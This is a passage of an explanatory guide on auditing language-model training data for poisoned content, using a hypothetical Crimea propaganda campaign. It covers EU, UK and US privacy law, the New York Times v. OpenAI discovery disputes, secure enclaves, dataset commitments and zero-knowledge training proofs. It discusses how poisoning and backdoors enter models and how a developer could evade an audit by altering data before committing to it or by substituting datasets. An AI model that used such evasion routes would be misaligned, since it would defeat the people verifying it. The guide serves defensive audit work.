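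Data meets the No Inference criterion only if no one can draw a specific and meaningful conclusion about an identifiable person from that person's own data. If a comment mentions the writer's village, job and brother in the navy, someone who knows the family could work out who wrote it and learn that person's view of Crimea, even if the newspaper has deleted the page.

The developer could make the university promise not to search for the sentences. The EDPB gives such promises limited weight, because a contractual ban is not a legal prohibition and should only supplement technical measures. It also cautions against assuming that nobody will identify people because nobody has a motive to, and it expects AI agents to make identification easier. If even one author is identifiable, the whole file counts as containing personal data unless the developer separates the identifiable part from the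 rest.

Under these tests, pseudonymisation protects the suspected propagandists in the investigation with 900 matching comments better than it protects the bystanders. The 280 nearly identical comments came from 12 accounts, so a search for the slogan would return all 12 without showing which one is account 7. Searching for any of the 600 comments with their own wording would lead straight to the person who wrote it, who may have nothing to do with the campaign. The propagandists' advantage may disappear once the auditor also sees when account 7 posted and what else it wrote.

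A safer option is to give the university only totals, such as copies per week and accounts per website. The EDPB considers aggregated data generally harder to trace to individuals, though small groups remain a risk. From these totals, the researchers could see whether the comments came in a sudden wave, but they couldn't check whether the developer's search had mistaken people quoting the slogan for people spreading it.

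Private conversations with a chatbot resemble the Banco Popular comments more closely, because a search engine won't find them. But a year of one person's chats is so detailed that the developer would have to remove far more than the account name.

The Council's proposed Article 25a would write part of this approach into the GDPR. According to Cornelißen, if a recipient who can't identify anyone passes pseudonymised data to someone who can, the transfer would again count as processing personal data. The Commission had originally proposed nearly the opposite. In wording quoted by the IAPP, information would not become personal for one organisation "merely because a potential subsequent recipient" could identify the person.

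The difference matters most when researchers publish. If a university quotes three comments in a paper, any reader can look up the text with a search engine. Under the EDPB's draft, the comments could be personal data for the university even before publication, if it was reasonably likely to pass them to someone able to identify who wrote them.

The EDPB would also have to explain what effective pseudonymisation looks like in practice. In an earlier version, numbered Article 29a, the Council of the EU wanted the EDPB to issue a formal opinion with criteria. Such criteria could help with private chats but would do little for comments that are still online, because a university could identify a comment's author itself by searching for a sentence from it.

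## How do UK and US rules differ?

UK law is less strict on auditors than EU law in two ways. A company investigating a crime can skip the balancing test, and more investigations count as research. In the US, state privacy laws don't cover most public web text, so the main restrictions apply to users' conversations. US courts can also order a company to let an opponent in a lawsuit inspect its training data, as OpenAI has had to do.

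### The UK's list of approved purposes

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its own version. The changes that matter most to an audit come from the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* and took effect on 5 February 2026. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's privacy regulator, states in *National security and defence exemption* that all the Act's data protection provisions are now in force.

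The Act created a new legal basis called recognised legitimate interest. A company that relies on it doesn't have to weigh its interest against people's rights, because Parliament has already decided that the purpose justifies the intrusion. The company must still show that it needs the data for one of the five purposes in Schedule 4 of the Act:

- giving data to an organisation that has asked for them to carry out a public task
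- national security, public security or defence
- responding to an emergency
- detecting, investigating or preventing crime, or catching and prosecuting offenders
- safeguarding a vulnerable person

Auditing an AI model isn't on the list. Network security appears elsewhere in the Act, but only as an example of an ordinary legitimate interest. So a developer that searches its crawl for the Crimea comments in order to repair its chatbot must pass the same three-step test as in the EU.

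The developer could avoid the balancing test if it were investigating a crime. The ICO's *Crime condition* confirms that private companies can use this purpose and gives the example of an insurer looking for fraudulent claims. Breaking into a developer's storage to plant documents is a crime under the Computer Misuse Act 1990. Posting one-sided comments usually isn't a crime, but the foreign interference offence in the National Security Act 2023 can cover people who conceal their identity to influence British politics for a foreign power. If a leak showed that a Russian agency had paid for comments on British newspapers' websites, the developer could reasonably argue that tracing the comments was part of investigating a crime.

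The argument is much weaker if the only evidence is a slanted chatbot and a hunch. The ICO says using the data must be a targeted and proportionate way to achieve the purpose, not just a useful one. Searching for the phrases in the leak could meet that standard, but collecting every pro-Russian comment to see whether any were criminal probably couldn't.

Political opinions keep their extra protection under the new basis, but the UK's Data Protection Act 2018 lets companies process such data to prevent or detect unlawful acts if this serves a substantial public interest and asking for consent would defeat the purpose. An auditor in the EU has to look for a comparable law in each member state. The ICO expects that a company whose purpose meets the crime condition will probably also meet one of the conditions for using data about offences.

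Private companies can also rely on national security, but under the ICO's *National security, public security and defence condition*, there should be a threat that the data would help to prevent or contain. Three hundred comments about Crimea would rarely pose such a threat. Disclosure for a public task could be more useful to an outside investigator. If a public body with legal authority to study foreign interference asked for the 280 comments from the 12 accounts, and needed them, the developer could hand them over without a balancing test.

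The ICO notes in *What is the recognised legitimate interest basis?* that people can still object to processing under this new basis. Ministers can add purposes to the list with Parliament's approval, but only to protect certain public interests, such as public security. They could conceivably add audits that look for foreign manipulation, but probably not audits that check product quality.

### Reuse and research in the UK

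The UK uses the same five factors as the EU to decide whether reusing data is compatible with the original purpose. But its new Article 8A also lists reuses that are automatically compatible, including checking or demonstrating that the company complies with the data protection principles.

This could cover part of an audit. Accuracy is one of the data protection principles, so a developer could argue that searching for the article that falsely accuses the Ukrainian official complies with the law. The argument doesn't cover a false statement about who owns Crimea, because that isn't personal data. *What does data protection law say about the compatible reuse*, ICO guidance from March 2026, gives a more modest example, in which a company later decides to pseudonymise its data as a security measure.

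A company also doesn't need to assess compatibility when it reuses data for purposes such as investigating crime, protecting public security or obeying a court order, as the Act's explanatory notes set out. The reuse must still be necessary and proportionate and, as in the EU, have a legal basis.

Research counts as compatible as well, and the UK defines it broadly. Research qualifies if it "can reasonably be described as scientific". The definition can include commercial projects and technological development, no matter who pays for them. It doesn't require independence or publication, two factors in the EDPB's draft guidelines that count against a company's internal investigation. A developer that followed a written plan to test several methods of finding poisoned data would have a good claim to be doing research in the UK, even if it kept the results private. The claim would be weak if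 its engineers just spent a weekend searching for one bad document.

If users consented to training on their chats, the ICO says the developer can't treat research as automatically compatible with that purpose, so it would need new consent for the research. It could still reuse the chats without new consent to comply with the data protection principles. It could also reuse them to investigate a crime if it couldn't reasonably be expected to ask for consent, which would be easy to argue if the person were suspected of poisoning the model.

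The UK has also relaxed its notice rules for researchers. A controller that collected data directly from people no longer has to tell them about a new research purpose if doing so would be impossible or take disproportionate effort. EU law has no such exception for users' conversations, although the European Commission proposed one in the Digital Omnibus.

### What the ICO wants kept and deleted

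In its guidance on AI security and data minimisation, the ICO tells technical teams to record every movement of personal data. It considers clear audit trails necessary for accountability. It also tells teams to delete intermediate files containing personal data, such as compressed copies made to transfer data between systems, as soon as the files are no longer needed.

For most companies, these two pieces of advice don't conflict. A compressed copy of a file adds nothing once the file has arrived. But training data also pass through versions that differ, such as those before and after a filter removes duplicates. A developer that deletes the earlier version as an intermediate file should first log the duplicates, or the audit trail will show only that a filter ran on a certain date.

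This guidance predates the 2025 Act, and the ICO's 2026 guidance on reuse and recognised legitimate interests doesn't address training-data audits. A UK developer still has to work out for itself how long it can justify keeping a file for an investigation.

### Why US privacy law mostly ignores public web text

The US has no general federal privacy law. About 20 states have their own, and these laws usually exclude publicly available information, partly because the First Amendment protects the use of truthful public information.

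The exclusion in the California Consumer Privacy Act is broad. It covers government records, information in widely distributed media, and anything a business reasonably believes a person has lawfully made available to the general public. It also covers information from someone to whom the person disclosed it without restricting the audience, and lawfully obtained, truthful information on a matter of public concern. The Crimea comment on the newspaper's website and the user name beside it almost certainly fall within the exclusion, but in the EU both would be personal data.

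But the exclusion has limits. A post to a closed group isn't public just because a crawler copied it, and data that hackers stole and posted online were not lawfully made available. California's attorney general concluded in 2022 that a profile a business infers about someone can be personal information even if the facts behind it came from public records. If the developer labels the 12 accounts "probably Russian operatives", those labels may fall under California's law even though the comments don't.

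User conversations are personal information in California. A business may collect, use, keep and share them only as reasonably necessary and proportionate to the purpose of collection, or to another disclosed purpose compatible with the context. Under the state's regulations, this depends on what an average consumer would expect. The rule combines the GDPR's principles of purpose limitation and data minimisation, but it doesn't require a separate legal basis for each use.

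California also recognises "security and integrity" as a business purpose, which the statute defines to include a business's ability to resist "malicious, deceptive, fraudulent, or illegal actions" and to help prosecute those responsible. In the EU, the security argument is strong for a backdoor but weak for propaganda. California's definition could cover both, since 300 comments from invented readers are deceptive even if nobody broke into anything. It would also cover some tracing of the people behind them. A search of users' chats must still be proportionate, so the developer should search for the campaign's phrases before reading anyone's whole history.

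A user in California can ask a business to delete information it collected from them, but the business may keep what it reasonably needs for security and integrity, or to find and repair errors. If someone who had poisoned the training data asked for deletion during an investigation, the request would probably fail.

Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act is stricter. It has applied to companies' processing since April 2026, and it lets them collect only the personal data reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a product or service the consumer requested. For sensitive data, such as data on health or religion, the use must be strictly necessary for that product or service. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe hasn't requested an audit, so a developer would struggle to justify collecting extra details about its users in case it later needs to investigate them. The Act still allows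 companies to respond to security incidents and deceptive activity. It also excludes publicly available information, so it affects an audit of conversations much more than an audit of a web crawl.

California's law covers only businesses above a certain size, so it usually doesn't apply to a university that studies the data. In the EU, a university must comply with the GDPR like any other controller.

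### Can a chatbot company show conversations to an auditor?

The Stored Communications Act, a US federal law from 1986, generally bars a company that offers a communication service to the public from disclosing the contents of stored messages to anyone outside the company. It may disclose them with the consent of the sender or recipient, or where disclosure is necessary to protect its own rights or property. US courts have generally held that a subpoena in a civil case doesn't override the ban. The company may give other records, such as login times, to a private party, but the government normally needs a legal order to get them.

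The Act affects an audit only when a developer wants to show conversations to an outside firm or a university. It doesn't stop a company from searching its own messages.

It is unclear whether the Act applies to chatbots, because Congress wrote it with email and rented computer time in mind. Someone who writes to ChatGPT is arguably writing to OpenAI, much as a shopper writes to a retailer. Courts have held that a company doesn't become a communication service just by receiving its customers' messages. The argument is weaker for group chats, where users also write to each other.

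The Act also protects material that a company stores or processes for its users, but only if the company isn't authorised to access the contents for other purposes. Training a model seems to be another purpose. In 2024, a California appeals court used similar reasoning to hold that Snap and Meta couldn't rely on the Act to withhold a user's messages, because both companies use such content for their own business. The state's Supreme Court agreed to review the case. If the reasoning applies to chatbots, users who opt out of training may have more protection under the Act than those who don't.

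To be safe, a developer could ask users to consent to outside audits, or have its own staff run search terms written by the auditor. The exception for protecting the company's property might cover a security firm investigating a backdoor, but it would be hard to apply to a university's study of propaganda.

### How newspapers got into OpenAI's training data

The best documented outside inspection of training data came from a copyright dispute. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training on its articles, and other newspapers and authors brought similar cases. In US civil cases, each side can demand evidence that is relevant and proportionate to the dispute. This process, called discovery, gave the newspapers access that no privacy regulator or research programme had offered them.

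OpenAI provided two virtual machines (computers simulated in software) on which the newspapers' experts could search its training datasets. eWeek's *OpenAI's Shocking Blunder* reports that OpenAI's engineers erased the contents of one of them on 14 November 2024, and the newspapers had to redo weeks of work. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but according to the newspapers the folder structure and original file names were missing, so they couldn't tell where their articles had been used. OpenAI denied that any files were lost and blamed a configuration change that the newspapers had requested.

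Microsoft's arrangements relied more on physical controls. Under the *Training Data Inspection Protocol* (2025), the newspapers' experts would examine the data in a secure room, on a secured laptop cut off from unauthorised devices. Microsoft had to provide adequate tools for viewing and searching the data, and to produce the data as it kept them in the ordinary course of business. The last condition is worth copying in any audit contract because it bars a company from tidying the files first.

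People who inspect training data in a secure room depend on the tools available there. In July 2026, the News Plaintiffs (2026) asked the court to punish OpenAI for allegedly misrepresenting its ability to search its training datasets. Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight* reports their claim that OpenAI hid for two years that it had tools to find their content in both the training data and ChatGPT's answers. If these allegations by OpenAI's opponents are right, the newspapers spent months searching by hand for content that OpenAI could have found for them.

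### The fight over users' conversations

The newspapers also wanted ChatGPT conversations, to see how often the model reproduced their articles. In January 2025, magistrate judge Ona Wang refused to order OpenAI to preserve them all, but asked whether it could separate or anonymise the chats that users had asked it to delete. OpenAI cited its users' wishes and privacy laws around the world. By May, it still hadn't said whether it would set such chats aside without a court order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May therefore directed OpenAI to preserve all output logs it would otherwise delete from then on, even if a user requested their deletion or a privacy law required it.

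In June, in *The New York Times Company v. Microsoft Corporation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the order to preserve deleted chats threatened the privacy of hundreds of millions of users and that there was no evidence it was needed. District judge Sidney Stein left the order in place. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025), he thought the court could infer that some users would delete chats because they were using ChatGPT to infringe copyright. The same inference would apply to someone poisoning training data, but here it justified keeping the deleted chats of a great many people who had no wrongdoing to hide.

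On 9 October, the *Stipulation and Order* (2025), which both sides had agreed to, ended OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already preserved.

By then, the parties were arguing over a sample of 20 million conversations. OpenAI offered to search the sample itself and hand over only the conversations that involved the plaintiffs' work. On 7 November 2025, Wang instead ordered it to produce all 20 million after removing identifying details, which OpenAI had already spent two and a half months doing. She found that OpenAI had not explained why users' privacy needed more protection than this and the existing protective order, which limits who may see the evidence. She also cited a case in which music publishers had obtained a sample of 5 million records from Anthropic.

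OpenAI (2025) objected on privacy grounds, and its updated memorandum in December also opposed a second order to give the same conversations to the authors who were suing it. In January 2026, Stein upheld both orders, as the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports. His reasons, summarised in Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026), address most of the objections:

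| OpenAI's objection | The court's answer |
|---|---|
| Users' privacy needs stronger protection, as in an earlier case about wiretaps | Users gave OpenAI their chats voluntarily, whereas the people in the wiretap case didn't know anyone was recording them |
| Producing the whole sample exposes private chats | The smaller sample, the removal of identifying details and the protective order protect users adequately |
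| A search for relevant chats would be less intrusive | The court doesn't have to choose the least burdensome option |
| Most of the chats don't reproduce the plaintiffs' work | Those chats may still be relevant, for example to OpenAI's defence of fair use |

The third answer shows how far US discovery differs from the GDPR. An EU developer that gave an auditor 20 million conversations would have to explain why a targeted search wasn't enough. The newspapers can reasonably reply that OpenAI would have run that search and might have missed something. But detailed chats can still identify their authors after OpenAI removes the names.

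In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs from before it added a filter against reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The Associated Press' *Trump administration backs OpenAI in New York Times' copyright case* (2026) reported in September that the US government had sided with OpenAI on using news articles for training. In early November, the parties were still waiting for a summary judgment, a ruling without a trial, on claims covering 10.8 million works, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (2026).

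Few auditors could do what the newspapers did. They would need a legal claim, a large budget and several years, and a protective order could prevent them from publishing what they found. A company that lost money because of a backdoor might have a claim against the developer, but someone who dislikes a chatbot's answer about Crimea wouldn't. An American court's order also isn't enough by itself to let a European developer send personal data to the US. Article 48 of the GDPR recognises such orders only if they are based on an international agreement, though the GDPR may allow the transfer on other grounds.

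### The same search under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer searches for the phrases from the Crimea campaign, first in its web crawl and then in its users' conversations.

| Rules | Web crawl | User conversations |
|---|---|---|
| EU | Probably lawful under legitimate interest if the developer masks user names, but it needs an exception for political opinions | Harder to justify, and the developer must tell users about a new purpose |
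| UK | Much the same, but with no balancing test if the search is necessary to investigate a crime | The crime route is available here too; research on chats collected with consent needs new consent |
| California | Mostly outside the state's privacy law, although profiles of the authors may be covered | Allowed if reasonably necessary and proportionate for security and integrity; federal law may restrict showing the chats to outsiders |

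## Can secure enclaves and cryptographic proofs replace direct access to the data?

A secure enclave can replace direct access to training data when the auditor already knows what to look for, such as the phrases from the Crimea campaign. It works less well when the auditor has to read the data to work out what to search for. Cryptographic proofs can show that a model was trained on a particular dataset while keeping both secret, but researchers have so far managed this only for small models and for fine-tuning. The proofs also don't show whether the dataset contains poisoned data. An audit using either technique still needs a legal basis under the GDPR.

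### An enclave audit, step by step

A secure enclave is an isolated area of a computer. The computer's chip encrypts the enclave's memory, so even the machine's operator can't read the data inside. The chip can also produce an attestation, a signed statement of which software the enclave is running. Two organisations that don't trust each other can therefore run a program on data that one of them wants to keep private.

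Suppose an outside auditor wants to know how many comments in the developer's 2024 crawl contain the campaign's phrases, and the developer doesn't want to hand over the crawl. The audit could go like this:

1. The developer commits to the dataset. It hashes every document, then hashes the results together in pairs, and repeats this until a single hash remains, which it publishes. Cryptographers call this structure a Merkle tree and the final hash its root.
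2. The auditor writes a search program and tests it on mock data, which are invented documents in the same format as the real ones.
3. Both sides inspect the program and agree on what it may output, for example the number of matching comments per website and week.
4. One side starts an enclave, often on a rented cloud machine. The chip signs a hash of the software it has loaded, and each side compares this with the hash of the software it approved.
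5. The developer sends the dataset into the enclave over an encrypted connection. The enclave recomputes the root, stops if it differs from the published one, and otherwise runs the search.
6. The enclave releases the agreed totals and shuts down, which destroys the key to everything in its memory.

If anyone changes a comma in any document, the root changes too. The developer can also prove that one particular document belongs to the dataset without showing the others, by revealing the hashes that connect it to the root. For 3 billion documents, this takes

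$$\lceil \log_2 (3 \times 10^9) \rceil = 32$$

hashes of 32 bytes each, or about a kilobyte. The developer should mix a secret random value into each document's hash, so that nobody can test guesses about a comment's wording.

Searching for phrases needs little computing power. The OLMo models' training data contain 4.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 18 terabytes of text if a token averages four bytes. A single enclave reading one gigabyte per second would scan all of it in about five hours.

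There seems to be no published test of this whole procedure on training data. EleutherAI's *third party evals* describes the closest example, a pilot in which outside evaluators searched more than 200,000 private documents for the names of three fairly harmless biological agents. The evaluators used PySyft, a tool from the non-profit OpenMined for running code on data that the code's author can't see. EleutherAI, a research group acting as the developer, reviewed their program, inspected the roughly 60 documents it flagged, and gave the evaluators only a summary.

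The evaluators could not verify that EleutherAI had run their program on the promised data, and the group lists this verification as future work. An enclave could provide it. In an audit of training data, the developer already has the data and could keep them from the auditor by running the search itself, so the enclave would mainly provide evidence that the developer ran the agreed search on the committed dataset.

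### Who has to trust whom?

Both sides of an audit that uses secure enclaves still have to trust the chip manufacturer. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains that the manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to derive the key that signs its attestations. The manufacturer also publishes certificates so that anyone can check the signature. The protection fails if the secrets leak or if the manufacturer colludes with the cloud company.

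An attestation proves only that the enclave is running software with a certain hash. The parties also need to know what that software does. Ideally, its source code is public, so anyone can rebuild it and confirm that the hash matches. The developer has to check that the auditor's program can't leak comments, and the auditor has to check that nobody at the developer can log in after the attestation and change the search. Researchers have found several ways to spy on enclaves or tamper with them, so both sides should reject attestations from hardware that lacks the latest security fixes.

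Researchers have so far built enclave systems to test models, not to search training data, but these systems give some idea of the scale and time involved. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* (Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues) describes a 2024 pilot with staff from Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute. The participants ran GPT-2, a small public model, on five rows of biology questions. With everyone on the same call, the process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Moving the data and computing the result took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that, and people spent the rest writing, reviewing and approving the test.

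In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues ran three safety benchmarks, with 500 prompts each, on a compressed Llama model with 8 billion parameters. Their design publishes the attested score in a public log, and users can later get an attestation that the model answering them is the one that was tested. Without this, a company could have one model audited and sell another. Amazon's enclaves could not use a graphics processor (GPU), so the model produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU, and each token cost about 48 times as much. Most of the difference came from running without a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The researchers expect a version with a suitable GPU to cut the total overhead to as little as fivefold.

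In August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a pilot that used a commercial model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. Two outside evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, sent secret prompts into an enclave on an Nvidia GPU, and Google sent in the model. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* notes that the 2024 pilot had used only public material, so this was the first time two organisations had protected real secrets from each other in this way. The technical report puts the computing overhead below 5%, but that figure comes from Nvidia and was not measured in the pilot.

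The Gemini pilot depended heavily on trust in Google, which owned the model, ran the cloud, and signed and verified the attestation. Some of the model's code was proprietary, so the evaluators couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted these limits. An auditor who suspected a developer of hiding a poisoned dataset would be unwise to accept the same terms, and should at least have someone other than the developer verify the attestation.

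Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several manufacturers' hardware, so that everyone can choose which attestation to trust. But the data would then sit in several enclaves, and a flaw in any one of them could leak everything. That risk may be acceptable for benchmark questions but is harder to justify for a web crawl full of people's comments.

### Why the date of the commitment matters

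Suppose the developer published the root in March 2024, before training the model. When users notice the Crimea answers in 2026, the developer can't quietly remove the campaign's 280 comments, because the remaining documents would produce a different root.

Now suppose the developer publishes its first root in November 2026, after newspapers have reported the story. It could delete the comments the day before publishing the root. The enclave would then correctly attest that the search had found nothing in the committed dataset, and the auditor couldn't tell that the dataset had changed. A late commitment still prevents changes during the audit, but it can't show what the developer did in the previous two years.

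An early commitment takes little effort and reveals almost nothing about the data, so a developer could make one for every training run. To prove the date, the developer could file the root with a regulator or in a public log that nobody can edit. An honest developer can later use the commitment to show that it hasn't tampered with the evidence.

The commitment has to remain verifiable after erasure requests. If the developer deletes a comment but keeps its hash in the tree, the root still matches and the auditor can see that one document is missing. Because the EDPB treats such hashes as personal data, the developer should also delete the comment's secret random value, so that nobody can link the hash to the text. The auditor can still count the gaps, and would have reason to ask about a cluster of them on one newspaper's pages.

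Even an early commitment doesn't prove that the developer trained on exactly the committed data. The developer could commit to one dataset and then train on that dataset plus 250 extra documents. To rule this out, it would have to train the model inside enclaves or prove mathematically which data it trained on. Training a large model takes thousands of linked chips, but the pilots described above used at most one GPU enclave each.

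### What cryptographic proofs can show about training

With a zero-knowledge proof, a developer can convince an auditor that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. For example, the developer might prove that it has a dataset matching the published root, and that training on this dataset in the declared way produces the released model. The auditor doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer, but the proof takes a lot of extra computing.

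Earlier methods relied on records of the training process. In proof of learning, the trainer saves intermediate versions of the model so that someone else can check whether training leads from one to the next. In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025), Akgül, Borg and colleagues object that the trainer can select or manipulate these records. In 2023, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud proposed proof of training data, which also checks whether each saved version fits its most recent training examples unusually well, as a genuine version should. But the verifier needs the data to do this, so the method helps against a dishonest trainer more than it protects the people in the dataset.

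Zero-knowledge proofs of training keep the data secret, but at first they worked only for tiny models. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) compares several of these systems. One from 2023 took ten minutes to prove the training of a model with about 1,000 parameters, after taking more than an hour to commit to it. Kaizen, from 2024, needed nearly 15 minutes for a single training step of an image model with 10 million parameters. A large language model has thousands of times as many parameters and is trained over a great many steps.

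Akgül and colleagues reduce the computation needed by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which trains a small set of additional parameters. In their scheme, the developer first commits to the dataset with a Merkle tree in which each example's hash also covers its source, licence and processing. The developer then proves, for every training step, that the examples came from the committed dataset and that the parameters changed as the declared training method requires, and combines these proofs into one. When the researchers secretly altered the training settings, the proof failed, as intended.

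Each step took 16.8 seconds to prove with a smaller set of additional parameters and 31.2 seconds with a larger one. At 16.8 seconds per step, 10,000 steps would take nearly two days if the developer proved them one after another. The auditor can check the final proof in less than a fifth of a second. This is practical for a company that fine-tunes a model on a few hundred thousand examples, but the researchers say that proving changes to all of a model's parameters still requires a lot of computation.

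Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to avoid proving the training steps at all. They have a hospital in mind that signs a description of an approved dataset, which an AI company then uses to fine-tune a model. With each answer, the company supplies a proof that links the model to the signed description. For each layer of the model, the proof uses the value

$$B = \langle \Delta W, v \rangle$$

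where Δ*W* is the list of changes that fine-tuning made to the layer's parameters, and *v* is a list of random-looking numbers that the company derives from secret values tied to the signed description. To get *B*, the company multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. The proof shows that the hospital's signature is genuine and that the company calculated Δ*W* and *B* correctly.

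Any change to the parameters gives some value of *B*, whatever caused the change, so a company could apparently fine-tune its model on a different dataset, combine the result with the hospital's signed description and still produce a valid proof. Namazi and colleagues say their method statistically guarantees that the model was exposed to the approved data, but their formal security proof covers only forged signatures and false calculations, not this substitution. Each proof takes 0.8 to 1.5 seconds on a laptop, although the same paper's comparison with other systems lists 122 seconds. For an audit, the method provides better evidence that the hospital approved a dataset than that the company used it.

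zkLLMPoT certifies how a finished model scores on a test. It doesn't prove the training process, although its name is short for "zero-knowledge proof of training". The auditor chooses the test passages only after the developer has committed to the model's parameters, so the developer can't adjust the model to suit them. The developer then proves the score without revealing the parameters.

For a 512-token passage, generating a proof takes an estimated 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. Liang and colleagues got these estimates by adding up timings for separate operations on synthetic inputs, so a complete proof might take longer. Committing to one of the smaller models takes another two to three and a half minutes, but the developer only has to do this once.

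An auditor could use zkLLMPoT to show that a secret model assigns a higher probability to "Crimea is Russian" than to "Crimea is Ukrainian". They could also test whether the model assigns an unusually high probability to one of the campaign's comments, which can be a sign of memorisation. Neither result would identify the source of the slant, and Liang and colleagues warn against treating their certificate as a guarantee of provenance.

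### A valid proof about a poisoned dataset

A developer can prove that it trained a model on dataset D without revealing whether D is poisoned. The proof would be valid even if D contained the 280 poisoned comments. The auditor has to search D separately, and could use an enclave to do so.

The labels in D may also be false. Akgül and colleagues' system lets a developer prove that it kept within a quota, for example that no more than 5% of its examples were medical. It could also prove that no more than 1% came from state media. But the developer supplies the labels, so the proof is only as accurate as those labels. They can be wrong even if nobody lies. For example, a developer that labels pages by domain would file the CGTN press release on the Glassbridge network under its distributor rather than CGTN.

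D also need not contain everything that influenced the model. The fine-tuning proof starts from an existing model and covers only the later training, so it doesn't cover a slant the original model picked up from its own training data. If another model wrote some of the examples, D includes those examples without the data that shaped the model that wrote them, so a trait like the teachers' love of dolphins could pass unnoticed.

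All these proofs also need the developer's cooperation. *Auditing Data Provenance in LLM Fine-tuning via Intrinsic Distributional Fingerprints* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers a company that has trained on someone's private dataset and denies it. The owner can't force the company to produce a proof or add hidden marks to data that have already leaked. The method instead compares the meaning and word choice of the model's answers with the owner's dataset. This worked on medical and legal data even when the company had paraphrased them before training. The same method could help an outsider who has a large sample of a campaign's articles, but Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it can also help an attacker extract private data from a model.

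### Investigations don't follow a script

An enclave suits an auditor with one well-defined question, but an investigator often learns what to ask by looking at the material. Suppose the campaign's writers all misspell the name of a Crimean town in the same way. Someone reading the comments might notice this, search for the misspelling and find 200 more comments that contain none of the known phrases. An auditor who sees only totals would never notice the misspelling.

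EleutherAI's pilot shows how inaccurate a prepared search can be. The search for "subtilis", a bacterium with few alternative names, missed 21% of the relevant documents, and the search for "influenza" missed 43%. Of the documents returned by the search for "RSV", a respiratory virus, only 11% were relevant. EleutherAI and OpenMined could calculate these figures because they already knew which documents in the dataset were relevant. In a real audit, nobody knows in advance which comments belong to the campaign, so the auditor might not notice that the search had missed nearly half of them. EleutherAI suggests that a developer could release a few of the documents to help the auditor improve the search.

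Each improved search also needs another review. One half-hour review is manageable, but an investigation could easily need 20, and the developer's lawyers are unlikely to join every call. The developer may also refuse. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) notes that outsiders often have to work in a secure facility or accept significant limits on their questions. *Privacy-preserving third-party audits on Unreleased Digital Assets with PySyft* notes that a company building an interface for auditors can leave out the kinds of audit it dislikes, then turn down requests for them because of the cost. A contract could reduce this risk by listing the permitted reasons for refusing a search and naming someone to settle disputes.

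Another drawback of reviewing the code is that the developer learns what the auditor suspects. This matters if the phrases come from a confidential leak, or if the suspect works for the developer. The design in *Double Blind Evals* lets each side hide parts of its code, as long as those parts call only approved functions, none of which can send data out of the enclave.

A program that uses only approved functions can still reveal sensitive information. For example, it could count how many pro-Russian comments account 7 has posted, which would reveal one person's politics. An auditor could also request totals with and without a certain small website, then subtract to find that site's contribution. The two sides therefore need rules about results as well as code, such as a minimum group size, a limit on the number of similar queries, or random noise in the totals.

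### Opening the data in stages

Staged access is a compromise between sharing only totals and giving full access. The auditor sees more only if earlier results justify it. The Crimea audit could have three stages.

In the first, a program searches the whole crawl inside an enclave and releases only the number of matches per website and week. If it finds 900 matches and a third of them fall in the same week, the auditors have a reason to continue. They probably don't if the matches are spread evenly over two years.

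In the second stage, the auditors read the matching passages, with user names, contact details and links masked. They can then separate people who spread the slogan from people who quote it to refute it. They can also notice the misspelled town and go back to the first stage with a better search. To estimate how many comments the search missed, they should read a random sample of comments about Crimea that it did not flag. They should read on a machine without an internet connection, so that they can't look up who wrote the comments.

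The third stage covers identities. The enclave can replace user names with codes, so auditors need the real names only for something like a legal claim. Revealing each name should require separate approval, which the developer could enforce by encrypting the names and splitting the key between two people so that neither could reveal a name alone.

If the developer decides beforehand what would justify moving to each stage, the auditors are less likely to continue just because they have already spent a month on the previous one. The EU DisinfoLab case, in which the released files included Twitter names, is a good reason to separate the stages.

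### What privacy law still requires

Searching comments in an enclave is processing under the GDPR even if no human reads them, because the definition includes retrieving and using data by automated means. The developer therefore still needs a legal basis, a purpose compatible with the original one, and an Article 9 exception for the political opinions it is looking for. A company that rents out the enclave is probably the developer's processor. Under the EDPB's guidelines on controllers and processors, even a firm that only stores encrypted data for a client is a processor.

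The auditor may have duties too. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German education company ran a page on Facebook and received only anonymous statistics about its visitors. The CJEU held that the company was a joint controller with Facebook because it had helped to set the criteria for the statistics. A joint controller, the court said, doesn't need access to the personal data. A university that writes the search program and chooses its purpose seems to be in a similar position, even if only totals leave the enclave. *EDPS v SRB* might mean that the totals aren't personal data in the university's hands, but the university could still be responsible for the search that produced them.

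An enclave supports some of the GDPR's principles much better than others.

| Principle | How an enclave helps | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lawfulness, fairness and transparency | Hardly at all, though it is easier to explain a search whose code is fixed | Find a legal basis and an Article 9 exception, and inform people or rely on an exemption |
| Purpose limitation | Only the approved program can run, so nobody can use the enclave's copy for anything else | Show that the approved purpose is compatible |
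| Data minimisation | The auditor gets a result instead of the dataset | Justify searching everyone's documents |
| Accuracy | Not at all | Check whether the matches really belong to the campaign |
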